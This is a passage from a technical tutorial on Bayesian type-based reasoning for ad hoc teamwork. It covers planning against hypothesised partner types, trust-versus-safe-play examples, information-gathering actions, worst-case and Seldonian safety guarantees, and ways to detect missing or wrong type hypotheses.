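The first sum runs over the types θ and the second over the partner's possible actions b. H is the real history, and Ĥ is the real history plus any imagined future steps. Q is the value of the two actions together:

Q(a, b | Ĥ) = Σ T(s, a, b, s′) · [u(s, a, b) + γ · max E(a′ | Ĥ′)]

Here T is the probability that the two actions lead from state s to state s′, u is the agent's immediate reward, γ is the discount rate, and Ĥ′ is the imagined history extended by one step. The agent takes the action with the highest score and breaks ties at random.

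Each formula refers to the other, so the calculation never ends unless the task does. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, note that implementations either stop it after some time or sample possible futures. In their 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma games against exhibition visitors, the program looked up to ten rounds ahead, which gives about a million sequences with four possible outcomes per round. Foraging tasks have far too many sequences to list, so the agent has to sample.

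How well the agent plans matters even when it knows its partners' types. In one of the 2015 foraging tests, with three players and eight items, the best of six human players did better than a version of HBA that knew the true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's better planning.

### Simulating one partner at a time

Tree search builds a tree of possible futures from many *rollouts*, or simulated continuations of the interaction. Each rollout has three steps:

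1. Draw one type for the partner from the current belief.
2. Simulate the interaction. The drawn type supplies the partner's actions, and the agent's own actions are mostly ones that did well in earlier rollouts.
3. Add the total reward to the record of every action along the path.

After the last rollout, the agent takes the initial action that led to the best results across the rollouts. In Albrecht and Stone's foraging experiments, each rollout covered 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward at the end counted for about 0.6% of an immediate one.

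The simulated partner has to keep the drawn type for the whole rollout. If the search drew a new type at every step, a foraging partner might walk towards the furthest item, turn round to follow another robot, and then head for the heaviest item. None of the types on the list behaves like this, so the agent would plan for a partner that can't exist. Redrawing is correct only for a partner that changes type at random, which HBA's underlying model also allows.

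The difference also shows up in the earlier example, where the partner chose between option A (6 for itself, 0 for the observer) and option B (4 for each). After seeing one B, the observer assigned probabilities of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59 to λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The chance that the next two choices are both B is 0.54 if the partner keeps its type, but 0.48 if the search redraws its type for each choice.

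Keeping the type also lets the search learn from simulated evidence without applying Bayes' rule. Of 1,000 rollouts that start from the one-B belief, about 79 have a selfish partner, 333 have one with λ = 0.5, and 587 have an altruist. The simulated partner picks B in about 693 of them. Of those, 75% have an altruist, which is exactly the belief in λ = 1 after a second real B. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) adapted this technique from Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning. The technique works only if the tree has separate branches for different histories, since otherwise the agent can't respond differently to a simulated A and a simulated B.

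The HBA formula as written uses P(θ | H), the belief based on the real history, at every imagined step. It therefore leaves out this learning and in effect redraws the type each time. The two calculations agree once the belief has settled on a single type, but before that they can lead to different actions.

Albrecht and Stone's search has a similar limitation with parameters. It draws the type at random but uses a single estimate for each parameter, so every simulated partner of a given type has the same skill level. The agent therefore can't account for the benefit of learning the partner's skill through its actions. If the agent keeps a full belief over parameter values, it could draw the values from that belief at the start of each rollout too.

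### Trusting the partner or playing safe

Suppose the observer can now choose, each round, between trusting the partner to pick A or B and taking a safe option that gives the observer 3 and the partner 2. The observer learns nothing about the partner from the safe option. If it trusts the partner, the observer gets 4 when the partner picks B and 0 when the partner picks A, so for a single round, trusting is worthwhile only if the probability of B is above 0.75.

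After one B, the most likely altruism level is λ = 1. A partner with this level picks B with probability 0.881, so an observer that plans on the most likely value expects 4 × 0.881 = 3.52 from trusting, and trusts. Averaging over the belief gives a lower figure:

4 × (0.079 × 0.119 + 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.587 × 0.881) = 2.77

This is less than 3, so the observer should play safe. The first calculation leaves out a 41% chance that the partner is less altruistic. After two Bs, the average rises to 3.12, so trusting becomes the better choice even for a single round.

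| Partner's choices so far | Chance that the next choice is B | Value of trusting once |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.693 | 2.77 |
| B, B | 0.779 | 3.12 |
| B, B, B | 0.820 | 3.28 |
| B, A | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| B, B, A | 0.632 | 2.53 |

### When it pays to learn

Trusting after one B loses 0.23 points in the current round, but with several rounds left it has a second benefit, because another B would show the observer that trusting again is worthwhile.

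Suppose two rounds are left. Playing safe twice earns 6. If the observer trusts first, it should trust again after a B and play safe after an A. This plan earns

2.7734 + 0.6933 × 3.1154 + 0.3067 × 3 = 5.853

so safe play is still better. One further round isn't enough to recover the cost of the test.

With three rounds left, consider first what the observer can earn in the last two. If the partner has just picked its second B, the observer trusts, then trusts again after a third B or plays safe after an A:

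3.1154 + 0.7789 × 3.2818 + 0.2211 × 3 = 6.3349

If the partner picked A instead, the observer plays safe twice and earns 6. Trusting in the first of the three rounds is therefore worth

2.7734 + 0.6933 × 6.3349 + 0.3067 × 6 = 9.006

compared with 9.000 for playing safe throughout. With four rounds left, the figures are 12.17 and 12.00.

The example shows that the best action depends on the number of remaining rounds, even when the belief and the payoffs stay the same. The margin of 0.006 is too small to matter in practice, though, and a discount rate of 0.95 would reverse the decision. An observer that redrew the type at every simulated step would value trusting first at 2.77 + 3 + 3 = 8.77 and would play safe however many rounds were left.

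If the observer already knew the partner's λ, it would trust only an altruist and earn 3.31 per round on average. Over three rounds, this is a gain of 0.92 over safe play, far more than the 0.006 from trusting first. Trusting first gains so little because each test gives up a lot of expected payoff and a single choice is weak evidence.

The calculation assumes that the partner treats every round separately. A partner that thinks ahead might pick B to avoid getting 2 in the next round.

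### Four ways to use the same belief

The table compares four policies, each starting from the one-B belief and updating it after every observed choice.

| Policy | Payoff, one round | Payoff, three rounds | Computation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on the most likely λ | 2.77 | 9.006 | One plan | Ignores all other hypotheses |
| Draw one λ each round and plan on it | 2.87 | 8.80 | One plan per draw | Sometimes acts on an unlikely hypothesis |
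| Average over the belief, ignoring future learning | 3.00 | 9.000 | Every hypothesis at every step | May never test the partner |
| Average over the belief, including future learning | 3.00 | 9.006 | A tree of possible histories | Accepts early losses that pay off only if the model is right |

An agent that plans on the most likely value does as well as the best policy over three rounds, but only because its choices happen to match those of an agent that trusts in order to learn. It trusts because it is overconfident, expecting to earn 10.57. Over two rounds it earns 5.85, less than the 6.00 from playing safe.

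An agent can draw a single hypothesis and act on it, as Shi and colleagues' program does when assigning tasks to agents with hidden personas. This takes little computation, and the randomness makes the agent try out different hypotheses. The randomness is a drawback in short interactions like this one, where the observer trusts 59% of the time although playing safe has the higher expected payoff for the round. Shi and colleagues' program draws once per episode rather than once per round, so it acts on a bad draw for longer.

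Averaging without considering future learning gives the best result for one round but can keep the observer from learning the partner's type. After one B, the observer plays safe, learns nothing, and so plays safe again. If the partner is an altruist, the observer loses 0.52 points per round, or 52 over 100 rounds.

Planning that accounts for future learning solves this problem but takes the most computation. Each round can end in three ways (safe, A or B), so ten rounds have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories. In this game only the numbers of As and Bs matter, which reduces the histories to 66 different beliefs. Most tasks can't be reduced this way, so an agent has to sample the tree of possible histories.

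For a single decision, it is enough to average each action's value over the agent's belief about its partner. Planning on a point estimate is reasonable when that belief is already concentrated or mistakes do little harm. When the agent will meet the same partner many times and a safe action reveals nothing about that partner, the agent needs some way to value the information other actions could provide.

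### Actions chosen to reveal the partner

Research on this problem dates back to at least 1999, when, according to Albrecht and colleagues, Carmel and Markovitch studied optimal exploration in repeated games. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier based exploration on the value of information in 2003.

Many later methods add a bonus for information to the ordinary reward instead of calculating how much the information would increase future reward. One such bonus is *expected information gain*, the amount by which an action is expected to reduce uncertainty about the partner. After the partner has picked B once, trusting yields about 0.20 bits and playing safe yields none. The agent has to weigh this bonus against the reward, because if it maximised information alone, it would trust in every round, even with a partner that kept picking A.

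*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a robot car that makes this trade-off while learning a person's driving style. The car edges towards the other driver's lane to see whether the driver brakes, as an attentive driver would, or carries on, as a distracted one would. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) points out that such a robot has to reason in several stages, first predicting how people would respond to its action and then judging whether those responses would be informative.

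Testing people in this way can be dangerous. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a simulated robot car could accelerate or start to change lanes to find out whether a human driver would yield. When the cars were far enough apart or the robot was slow, this improved efficiency with almost no near-misses. When the robot was close and fast, a version with guided exploration waited for the human to go first and had a significantly lower near-miss rate than the unguided version.

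A robot can also help with a task while leading the person to a choice that reveals their goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call a state a *critical decision point* if the person would act differently there depending on their goal. They measure how much the person's actions would differ by adding up the differences between the predicted action probabilities for every pair of goals. The robot looks several moves ahead and picks an action that both advances the task and leads towards such a state.

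In one cooking example from Ghose and colleagues, the person may be making a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients, which both dishes need, and doesn't put anything in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to add the kale to one of them, which reveals the dish. Ghose and colleagues argue that a robot that only maximises information gain takes many wrong actions when recipes share steps, because it doesn't fully consider whether its actions fit the person's real goal.

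They report earlier and more accurate goal inference than the baselines, both in cooking with 30 recipes and in a game of hide-and-seek. The simulated cooking test favoured their method, because the simulated people followed the same task descriptions that were used to generate the robot's 300,000 training sequences. The general measure gives every pair of goals the same weight, so a robot could steer towards a state that distinguishes between two goals it has already ruled out.

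Shi and colleagues avoid this by weighting each pair of personas in their bonus by the current belief. In their public-goods game with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, the total loss compared with knowing every persona was 0.360 with the bonus and 0.985 without it, averaged over ten runs. Removing the bonus increased the loss with all four language models they tried. The standard error of the 0.360 is 0.142, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

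The bonus made no difference in one-off decisions, where there is no later choice to improve, or when the program had exact likelihoods. Its size doesn't depend on how many rounds are left. In the trust game, the same formula gives trusting a bonus of 0.96 points after one B. If the observer adds a quarter of this to the average payoff, using the weight from Shi and colleagues' experiment, trusting scores 3.01, more than safe play. Trusting is the right decision with many rounds left, but in the last round it loses 0.23 points for information the observer can't use. A designer should at least reduce the bonus to zero as the interaction ends.

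### Limiting the worst case

A plan with a higher average payoff can still have a considerable chance of earning less than safe play. In the three-round game, trusting until the first A has the better average. It earns 12 points with probability 0.44, but the other 56% of the time it earns 6, 7 or 8, which is less than safe play earns.

The simplest protection is a loss budget, such as never letting the observer's total fall more than 3 points behind what safe play would have earned. A round of trust gains 1 or loses 3, so the observer may trust only while it is level or ahead. If the partner picks A in the first round, the observer plays safe from then on. After three Bs and an A, it is level and may trust again. This limit doesn't use the observer's belief, so it holds for any partner, including one whose type isn't on the list.

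A stricter approach assumes that the partner will always do whatever hurts the agent most. The observer would then never trust anyone. Bernhard and Knoll take a middle course. They divide all physically possible behaviour into ranges, treat each range as a type, and assume the worst only within a type:

E(a) = Σ P(θ | H) · min Q(a, b)

The minimum runs over the actions b that are possible for type θ.

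Suppose a robot wants to cross in front of a car that will leave it a gap of between 0 and 20 m. Crossing is worth the size of the gap in metres minus 8, waiting is worth 0, and the robot is 90% sure that the gap will be above 10 m. The robot divides the possible gaps into ranges, called types, assumes the smallest gap within each type, and averages the resulting values by the types' probabilities. With a single type covering the whole range, the assumed gap is 0 and crossing is worth −8. With two types, 0 to 10 m and 10 to 20 m, crossing is worth 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 2 = 1. Splitting each type in half, with its probability shared equally, raises the value to 3.5, and further splits bring it closer to the ordinary average of 6. Using fewer types therefore makes the robot more cautious.

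In simulated intersection and lane-change tasks, this planner completed more trials than ordinary type-based planning and did as well as a planner that knew the others' true behaviour. It saves computation by choosing each simulated agent's worst-case action separately. Bernhard and Knoll argue that the result is close to the worst combination of actions in short interactions, but the method could miss a danger that arises only when two cars move at once.

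### A statistical guarantee before deployment

Robots that work alongside people may need stronger evidence that a policy is acceptable before anyone uses it. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, offer a method for this. *Seldonian* algorithms let the user define undesirable behaviour and limit the probability of returning a solution that violates the definition. The requirement has the form

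Pr(g(P) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g(P) is policy P's average score on something like avoiding collisions, measured from the lowest acceptable level, and δ is the permitted chance of error. The method chooses among candidate policies using recorded episodes:

1. Split the recordings into two parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate how the environment responds to actions and which listed type best explains each teammate.
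3. Use the second part to estimate how each candidate would have scored.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound for each score and discard every candidate whose bound misses a requirement.
5. Return the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward, or "No Solution" if none remains.

The third step evaluates policies that didn't produce the recordings. It uses *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to episodes that the candidate policy would have been more likely to produce. If the recorded robot trusted half the time and the candidate would trust 90% of the time, each recorded act of trust multiplies an episode's weight by 1.8. After 25 acts of trust, the weight is over two million, so a handful of episodes can dominate the estimate. Zorzi and colleagues reduce this problem by using the estimated environment and teammate types to predict the scores, then correcting the predictions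 with the weighted data.

A wrong type makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the method uses the known probabilities with which the recorded robot chose its actions. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the true type to be on the list, unlike most results about beliefs over types.

The guarantee also requires that the teammates behave the same way after deployment as in the recordings, and that their choices in a given state don't depend on which policy the robot uses. This excludes a teammate who becomes careless around a cautious robot. The guarantee applies to the average over many episodes, so a policy that passes a collision requirement may still cause a collision.

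The amount of data needed to show that a policy meets a limit depends on how close its average score is to that limit. In the trust game, suppose an observer has recordings of the plan of trusting until the first A, always starting from the one-B belief. The observer would need about 80 recordings to show with 95% confidence that the plan averages at least 8.5 points over three rounds, and about 650,000 to show that it averages more than 9.

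Zorzi and colleagues tested the Seldonian method in three simulated environments and compared it with the simpler method of choosing the policy that looked best. In a coordination game called Chain World, the simpler method picked an unacceptable policy 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the amount of data, while the Seldonian method never did. In a two-player version of blackjack, the Seldonian method needed at least 5,000 episodes before it began to return policies.

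In level-based foraging, it returned an acceptable policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes. The simple method always returned a policy, and with 5,000 or more episodes none were unacceptable. The requirement here was a minimum reward, so seeking the highest reward was enough to meet it. The guarantee is more useful when reward and safety conflict, as they did in the other two environments.

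These results use the less strict of two confidence bounds. This bound assumes that the average of the estimates is roughly normally distributed, and in blackjack the method occasionally picked a bad policy with it when there was little data. The stricter bound avoids the assumption but needs more recordings. The foraging test also had only 30 runs for each amount of data. Even with no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could be almost 10%, while the method was supposed to guarantee at most 5%.

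## Missing hypotheses, misleading priors and how to detect them

An observer can become very confident in one type even when the partner's true type isn't on its list.

Suppose that in the A/B example, the observer fetches the partner a tool before about half of the partner's choices. The partner responds to this kindness by picking B (4 points each) whenever the observer has just fetched it a tool, and otherwise picks A (6 for itself, nothing for the observer). The observer still considers only the types λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 with β = 1, and under none of them does the partner's choice depend on whether it was fetched a tool.

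After five Bs and five As, the probability of the record is about 0.000013 under both λ = 0 and λ = 1, and 0.00098 under λ = 0.5. The belief in λ = 0.5 is therefore 97%, and it rises to 99.97% after another five of each. Yet this type assigns A and B equal probability at every choice, although the partner's behaviour is fully predictable.

The error reduces the observer's reward if the observer can choose between trusting the partner and a safe option worth 3. It values trusting the partner at 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it takes the safe option and gets 3. If it knew the partner's rule, it could fetch a tool every time, trust the partner and get 4.

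Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with each other, so a confident belief doesn't show that the true type is among them. Adding a fourth type that responds to tools as the partner does but deviates 5% of the time would have solved the problem here. Even with a prior of 1%, this type would have a probability of 95% after the same ten choices.

### What the true type's presence guarantees

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht and colleagues prove that an observer's predictions eventually become correct under three conditions: the partner keeps one type throughout, the list includes this type, and every listed type has a positive prior. For any margin ε, however small, there is a time after which

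P · (1 − ε) ≤ true probability ≤ P · (1 + ε)

where P is the probability that the observer gives to any future course of the interaction that can really occur. Game theorists call this convergence *belief merging*. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer to tasks with changing states.

Kalai and Lehrer's condition, *absolute continuity*, requires the observer to give a positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. A list that includes the true type always meets this condition. For example, if the true type's prior is 0.1, the observer's initial probability for any event is at least a tenth of the event's true probability.

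An observer can predict an agent's behaviour correctly without knowing its type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a partner cooperates as long as the observer does. Once the observer defects, the partner starts defecting forever with probability q, which is either 0.1 or 0.5. If the observer defects once and the partner immediately starts defecting forever, the observer's probability that q = 0.5 rises from a prior of 0.5 to 0.83. It stays there because nothing the partner does afterwards depends on q. The observer predicts every later move correctly but never learns the partner's type.

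A programming detail can also violate the theorem's assumptions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy require a type to return the same probabilities whenever it receives the same history. A type that acts at random 20% of the time should return 0.9 for the better of two actions and 0.1 for the other. If the program instead makes the random draw internally, it will return 1 and 0 in 80% of calls. The observer will then probably rule out the true type permanently the first time the partner takes the worse action.

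### Why a continuous parameter breaks the condition

Now suppose the partner moves like a biased coin, going left with a fixed probability of 0.3, and the observer initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the long run, the share of left moves converges to exactly 0.3. This event has a true probability of 1, but the observer gives it 0, because a continuous distribution assigns zero probability to any single value. More data can't change this, since the updated belief is still a continuous distribution. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and so does belief merging in Kalai and Lehrer's sense.

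The estimate still converges. After k left moves out of n, the observer predicts another left move with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 300 left moves out of 1,000, that probability is 0.3004, and the standard deviation of the belief is about 0.014. The estimate converges whenever the prior gives some probability to every interval around the true value and different values produce different behaviour.

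The failure affects only predictions about the distant future. After those 1,000 moves, the observer assigns a probability of about 16% to the share of left moves in the next million falling between 0.297 and 0.303, although this is practically certain. More data would correct this prediction, but the observer would always get some prediction about a longer period wrong. A planner that discounts future rewards by 5% per step hardly depends on such long-range predictions, so it can use continuous parameters safely.

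A coarse grid can do more harm by leaving out the true value. In a mild case of this missing-hypothesis problem, the observer considers only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the true value is 0.33. Its belief will converge on 0.3, and its predictions for the next move will then stay wrong by 0.03 however much it observes.

### Partners who change type

The theorem also assumes that the partner's type is fixed. Albrecht and colleagues give an example where the partner draws one of two types at random in every round, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once the observer has seen both actions, each type has mispredicted, so both have likelihood zero and the posterior is undefined.

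With noisy types, the belief survives a change of type but can take a very long time to recover. In the A/B example, suppose an altruist (λ = 1) picks B ten times, then becomes selfish and picks A every time. An observer that assumes a fixed type must see 26 As before λ = 0 becomes its most probable hypothesis. Until then it favours first λ = 1 and later λ = 0.5, which fits a mixed record best.

Albrecht and colleagues study a *sum posterior*, which replaces the product of action probabilities in Bayes' rule with their sum:

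L(H | θ) = π(a₀ | H₀, θ) + π(a₁ | H₁, θ) + … + π(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ)

With the sum posterior, a single misprediction adds nothing to a type's score but doesn't erase it. In the example with two alternating types, the sum posterior converges to how often the partner uses each one. Albrecht and colleagues prove that this holds in general if, on average, the types eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop acting at random. Partners that explore less and less as they learn may come to meet the second condition.

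Logit types never do, and the result can be badly wrong. If the partner is always an altruist with β = 1, the sum posterior's probability for λ = 1 converges to 0.53 instead of 1. The sum posterior's values are useful as shares of time only when the types are nearly deterministic and clearly different.

With several partners, keeping a separate sum for each can miss correlations between their types. If two partners each switch between an A type and a B type but never have the same type at once, the observer will give each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, even though two of them never occur. Albrecht and colleagues' *correlated posterior* adds up the joint probabilities of the partners' actions and gives the correct probabilities under the same two requirements. It needs a table of all type combinations, whose size grows exponentially with the number of partners.

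A simpler remedy keeps Bayes' rule but allows for a change before every action:

P′(θ) = (1 − h) · P(θ) + h · P₀(θ)

Here P is the current belief, P₀ is the original prior and h is the assumed chance that the partner has just drawn a new type. With h = 0.05, λ = 0 becomes the most probable type after two As instead of 26, and its probability is 68% after three. But the observer is also more easily misled. An altruist picks A about 12% of the time, and each time it does, a settled belief in λ = 1 falls from 98% to 76%. A designer should therefore set h from recordings of how often partners change.

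Another approach is to detect when a teammate's behaviour pattern changes. Ravula and colleagues (2019) built a change-point detector for this, according to Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*. Such a detector suits partners that change rarely and abruptly. If a partner's skill level drifts, the model needs a parameter that can change slightly at every step, as in the driving methods that let social value orientation vary over time.

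None of these remedies would help with the partner that responds to tools. It seems to alternate between a selfish and an altruistic type, but it follows one fixed rule. An observer that models this as random switching will still predict each choice no better than chance. Before assuming that a partner changes type, an observer should check whether one of its own actions precedes each change.

### How the prior shapes the first moves

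Type-based agents often identify their partner within a few rounds, which suggests that the prior hardly matters. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, using the 78 repeated games mentioned at the start. They compared ten ways to compute a prior over ten types, which always included the true one. Opponents were either a randomly generated type, for 100 rounds, or one of two versions of fictitious play, for 10,000 rounds. The second version kept separate counts for each combination of moves in the previous round.

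Priors affected long-term payoffs with every kind of type and opponent. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they were not large. In the three examples that Albrecht and colleagues plot, average payoffs under the ten priors differ by at most about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 4. However, a difference of 0.1 points per round adds up to 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds.

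The prior's effect outlasts the agent's uncertainty about the opponent's type because the opponent is learning too. A different prior leads to different first moves, and the opponent adapts to them. By the time the agent knows the opponent's type, the opponent may have settled into a habit that is bad for the agent. An agent that plans far enough ahead can steer the opponent out of it.

Planning only a little further ahead sometimes made the prior matter more. If two types behave alike for the next two moves but differ on the fourth, an agent that looks one move ahead plays the same way whichever type it thinks it faces, but an agent that looks five moves ahead acts on the difference, so its first moves depend on the prior.

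Some priors had consistent effects. The "utility" prior favours types against which the agent would do well:

P(θ) ∝ U(θ)¹⁰

The prior favours types against which the agent would earn a higher total payoff over the first five rounds if it knew the type and played optimally. If the totals for two types are 15 and 12, their priors are 0.90 and 0.10. This prior consistently raised the agent's payoff compared with a uniform one. A prior based on the opponent's payoff consistently raised the opponent's payoff, total welfare and fairness. A prior that favoured a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so the benefit doesn't come merely from concentrating on fewer types.

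Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism under uncertainty. The agent acts as if its partner were promising, and soon finds out if it isn't. In the trust game, the utility prior gives λ = 1 a probability of 71% before the first choice. Trusting is then worth 2.87, and the observer will trust even with only two rounds left. With equal priors, trusting is worth 2.00, and the observer plays safe even with five left.

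However, the optimistic observer has no evidence for its 71%. Its prior is designed for choosing useful first moves and shouldn't be used to calculate the risk of a collision. The experiments also don't test what happens when the true type is missing from the hypotheses. In that case, the agent may never find out that its optimism was wrong.

### Finishing a task with the wrong types

An agent can complete its task even if every type it considers is wrong. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a partner alternates between L and R, starting with L, and the agent's task is to choose the same action as the partner once. The agent considers two types, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. In the long run, each type is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict R in the second round, so the agent completes the task by then at the latest.

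If the partner alternates between L and R starting with L, but the agent's only hypothesis is a partner that alternates starting with R, the agent expects the wrong action in every round. It plays R when the partner plays L and L when the partner plays R, so it always fails, even though it expects to succeed each time. Its belief in the hypothesised type stays at 100% because it has no other type to shift probability to, as long as that type gives every action at least a small probability.

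Albrecht and colleagues call such a type space *critical*. The agent can get into a set of situations with three properties:

- it believes that its chosen action may lead to completion;
- some other action really could;
- its own choices keep it in this set forever.

The foraging robots that had wrong parameters and kept repeating useless actions were probably in this kind of trap. The observer that plays safe because it expects a coin flip is in a related trap, because its safe play prevents the partner from choosing and so produces no further evidence that could correct the belief.

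To find out how good a wrong list can be, Albrecht and colleagues compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows the true types. They prove four results, each stronger than the one before:

1. If the task is possible for the ideal agent, it is possible for the real one. This holds if the type space isn't critical and the agent chooses only actions with a real chance of leading to completion.
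2. If the ideal agent always finishes, so does the real one. The type space must again not be critical, and the agent may enter only states that the ideal agent might enter.
3. Both agents finish with the same probability. Here the agent may choose only actions that the ideal agent might choose, and neither may prefer faster completion.
4. Both agents have the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps. This holds if a *probabilistic bisimulation* links the two processes, meaning that the states can be sorted into groups such that both agents move from group to group with the same probabilities.

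Software can check the fourth condition automatically, but only if it is given the partner's true behaviour. The check therefore helps a designer who wants to replace a complicated simulated partner with a simpler type, but a robot can't use it to find out whether its list of types suits an unfamiliar partner. The results also concern completion rather than payoff, so in a game with other rewards, an agent may satisfy all four conditions and still earn less than it could.

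A designer can add a learning model to the list of written types. If the model is certain to learn the partner's behaviour eventually, belief will shift to it and the agent will escape the trap. Albrecht and colleagues write that any standard modelling method would learn the L, R, L, R pattern. Plain fictitious play wouldn't learn it, but a version that keeps separate counts of what follows an L and what follows an R would.

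### When the best response to a type is wrong for everyone in it

Many systems learn in advance how to respond to each type from recordings or simulated games with many teammates. This creates what Xing and colleagues call *type confounding*, where the best response to a type on average can be the worst for every individual of that type.

In their example, Alice looks after other people's pets and has two ways of treating a cat. Of 1,000 customers whose cats got the first treatment, 600 were satisfied, compared with 500 of 1,000 for the second. Alice concludes that the first is better. When she looks at kittens and adult cats separately, the second turns out to be better for both. The following numbers would produce this result:

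| | Kittens satisfied | Adult cats satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 |
| Second treatment | 160 of 200 (80%) | 340 of 800 (43%) | 500 of 1,000 |

Kittens are easier to please, and Alice mostly gave them the first treatment. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and more data of the same kind would only make Alice more confident in the wrong answer. The same problem arises in ad hoc teamwork because an agent adjusts its policy while playing with particular teammates, so different policies are tried with different mixtures of teammates.

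To correct the comparison, she has to ask how each treatment would do with the same mixture of cats:

P(success | do(policy), type) = Σ P(success | policy, individual) · P(individual | type)

The "do" means that the policy is imposed on everyone instead of depending on who the teammate is. Half of the cats are kittens, so the first treatment scores 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% and the second 61%.

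CTCAT, a method by Xing and colleagues, corrects for this during training by reweighting interactions with the individuals within a type. In the example, among the cats that got the first treatment, each kitten would count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each adult 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. Xing and colleagues tested CTCAT on standard ad hoc teamwork tasks and real-world scenarios, and report that it is robust to type confounding.

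The correction assumes that the individual teammate is the only hidden influence and that the system knows during training which individual it is dealing with. It also needs some data on each individual with each policy, since reweighting can't make up for a combination that never occurred. If kittens and adult cats needed different treatments, reweighting would only find the best compromise, and the designer would have to split the type.

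The problem doesn't depend on how a system represents types, so it affects learned type vectors as well as handwritten types. Robot A avoids the problem when it plans against a written rule, because it calculates its response instead of learning one from past teammates. The problem can return if somebody fits the rule to pooled recordings of different robots.

### Checking the list on unfamiliar partners

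Before deployment, a designer can look for missing types by testing the list on *held-out partners*, whose behaviour wasn't used to write or fit the types. The data should be split by partner, because if the same partner's moves appear in both the fitting and test data, the test measures only how well the types describe partners already used to build them.

1. Set some partners aside, including some that follow rules unlike any on the list.
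2. Run the belief update on each of them. Before every action, record the probability that the current belief gives to each option.
3. Average −log p over all actions, where p is the recorded probability of the action that the partner then took. This is the *prediction loss*, and lower is better.
4. Compute the same loss with the correct parameters, with random parameters, and with a simple learning model.
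5. Let the agent plan with each version and compare the completed tasks or payoffs.

The comparison in step 4 helps locate the fault. If the loss is high even with the correct parameters, the types themselves are wrong. If it is low with the correct parameters but high with the estimated ones, the estimator is at fault. If random parameters do as well as correct ones, the parameters don't matter for predictions in this task. The correct parameters are known only in simulation. For real partners, a designer can instead use the values that best fit the complete record, but this makes the baseline look slightly too good.

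The learning model matters because a wrong type's observed loss can exactly match the loss it predicts. In the example with the tools, the type λ = 0.5 predicts a loss of 0.69 per choice, and the observed loss is also 0.69, so the error becomes apparent only when another model has a lower loss.

Another model counts Bs separately for choices with and without a tool, starting from one imaginary observation of each option. Its loss over the ten choices is 0.36 per choice, compared with 0.80 for the belief over three types, which is worse than guessing. If the observer includes the counting model from the start with a prior of 5%, its probability rises to 81% after the ten choices. The observer then puts the probability of a B after a tool is fetched at 0.79, which makes trusting worth 3.16, more than the safe option.

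A designer should also repeat each test with the partner's own type removed from the list, because the list is unlikely to contain a stranger's exact rule.

### Testing a hypothesis during the interaction

A robot that is already working with a stranger can't wait for such a comparison. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, present a test that runs alongside the interaction. It asks whether the partner's actions look like actions that the hypothesis would have produced. The hypothesis can be a single type or the whole belief, which also amounts to one rule for predicting actions. After every action, the test goes through these steps:

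1. Draw an action from the hypothesis for the same situation and add it to an artificial record.
2. Score the real and artificial records by how well each fits the hypothesis.
3. Average the difference between the two scores over all time steps so far.
4. Draw further artificial records, usually 50, and compute the same average for each. This shows which differences are normal if the hypothesis is right.
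5. Fit a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to these values.
6. Divide the height of the curve at the real difference by the height at its peak. Reject the hypothesis if the result is below 0.01.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use three scores. The first divides the predicted probability of the action taken by that of the most likely action. The second compares the probability of the action taken with the probabilities of actions typically sampled from the hypothesis. The third compares how often each action occurred with its overall expected frequency under the hypothesis.

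In the introductory example, a partner chooses among three actions five times, and the hypothesis assigns its choices probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. None of these is zero, so the observer can't reject the hypothesis outright. But the first score averages 0.47 over the five actions, whereas it would average about 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.12, if the hypothesis were right. Five actions are therefore enough to raise serious doubt.

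### How often the test is wrong

The main experiment used partners that chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with randomly generated probabilities and didn't react to anything. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps for each setting, half of them with a correct hypothesis. The test's accuracy, meaning the percentage of time steps at which it made the right decision, was often close to 100% for both correct and wrong hypotheses.

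The third score on its own was very poor at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because the overall frequencies of any two such partners become the same over time. Combining it with the second score also worked slowly when there were many actions. Average accuracy was still 90% with 10 artificial records instead of 50, and using 100 brought almost no improvement over 50. One update took less than 10 milliseconds.

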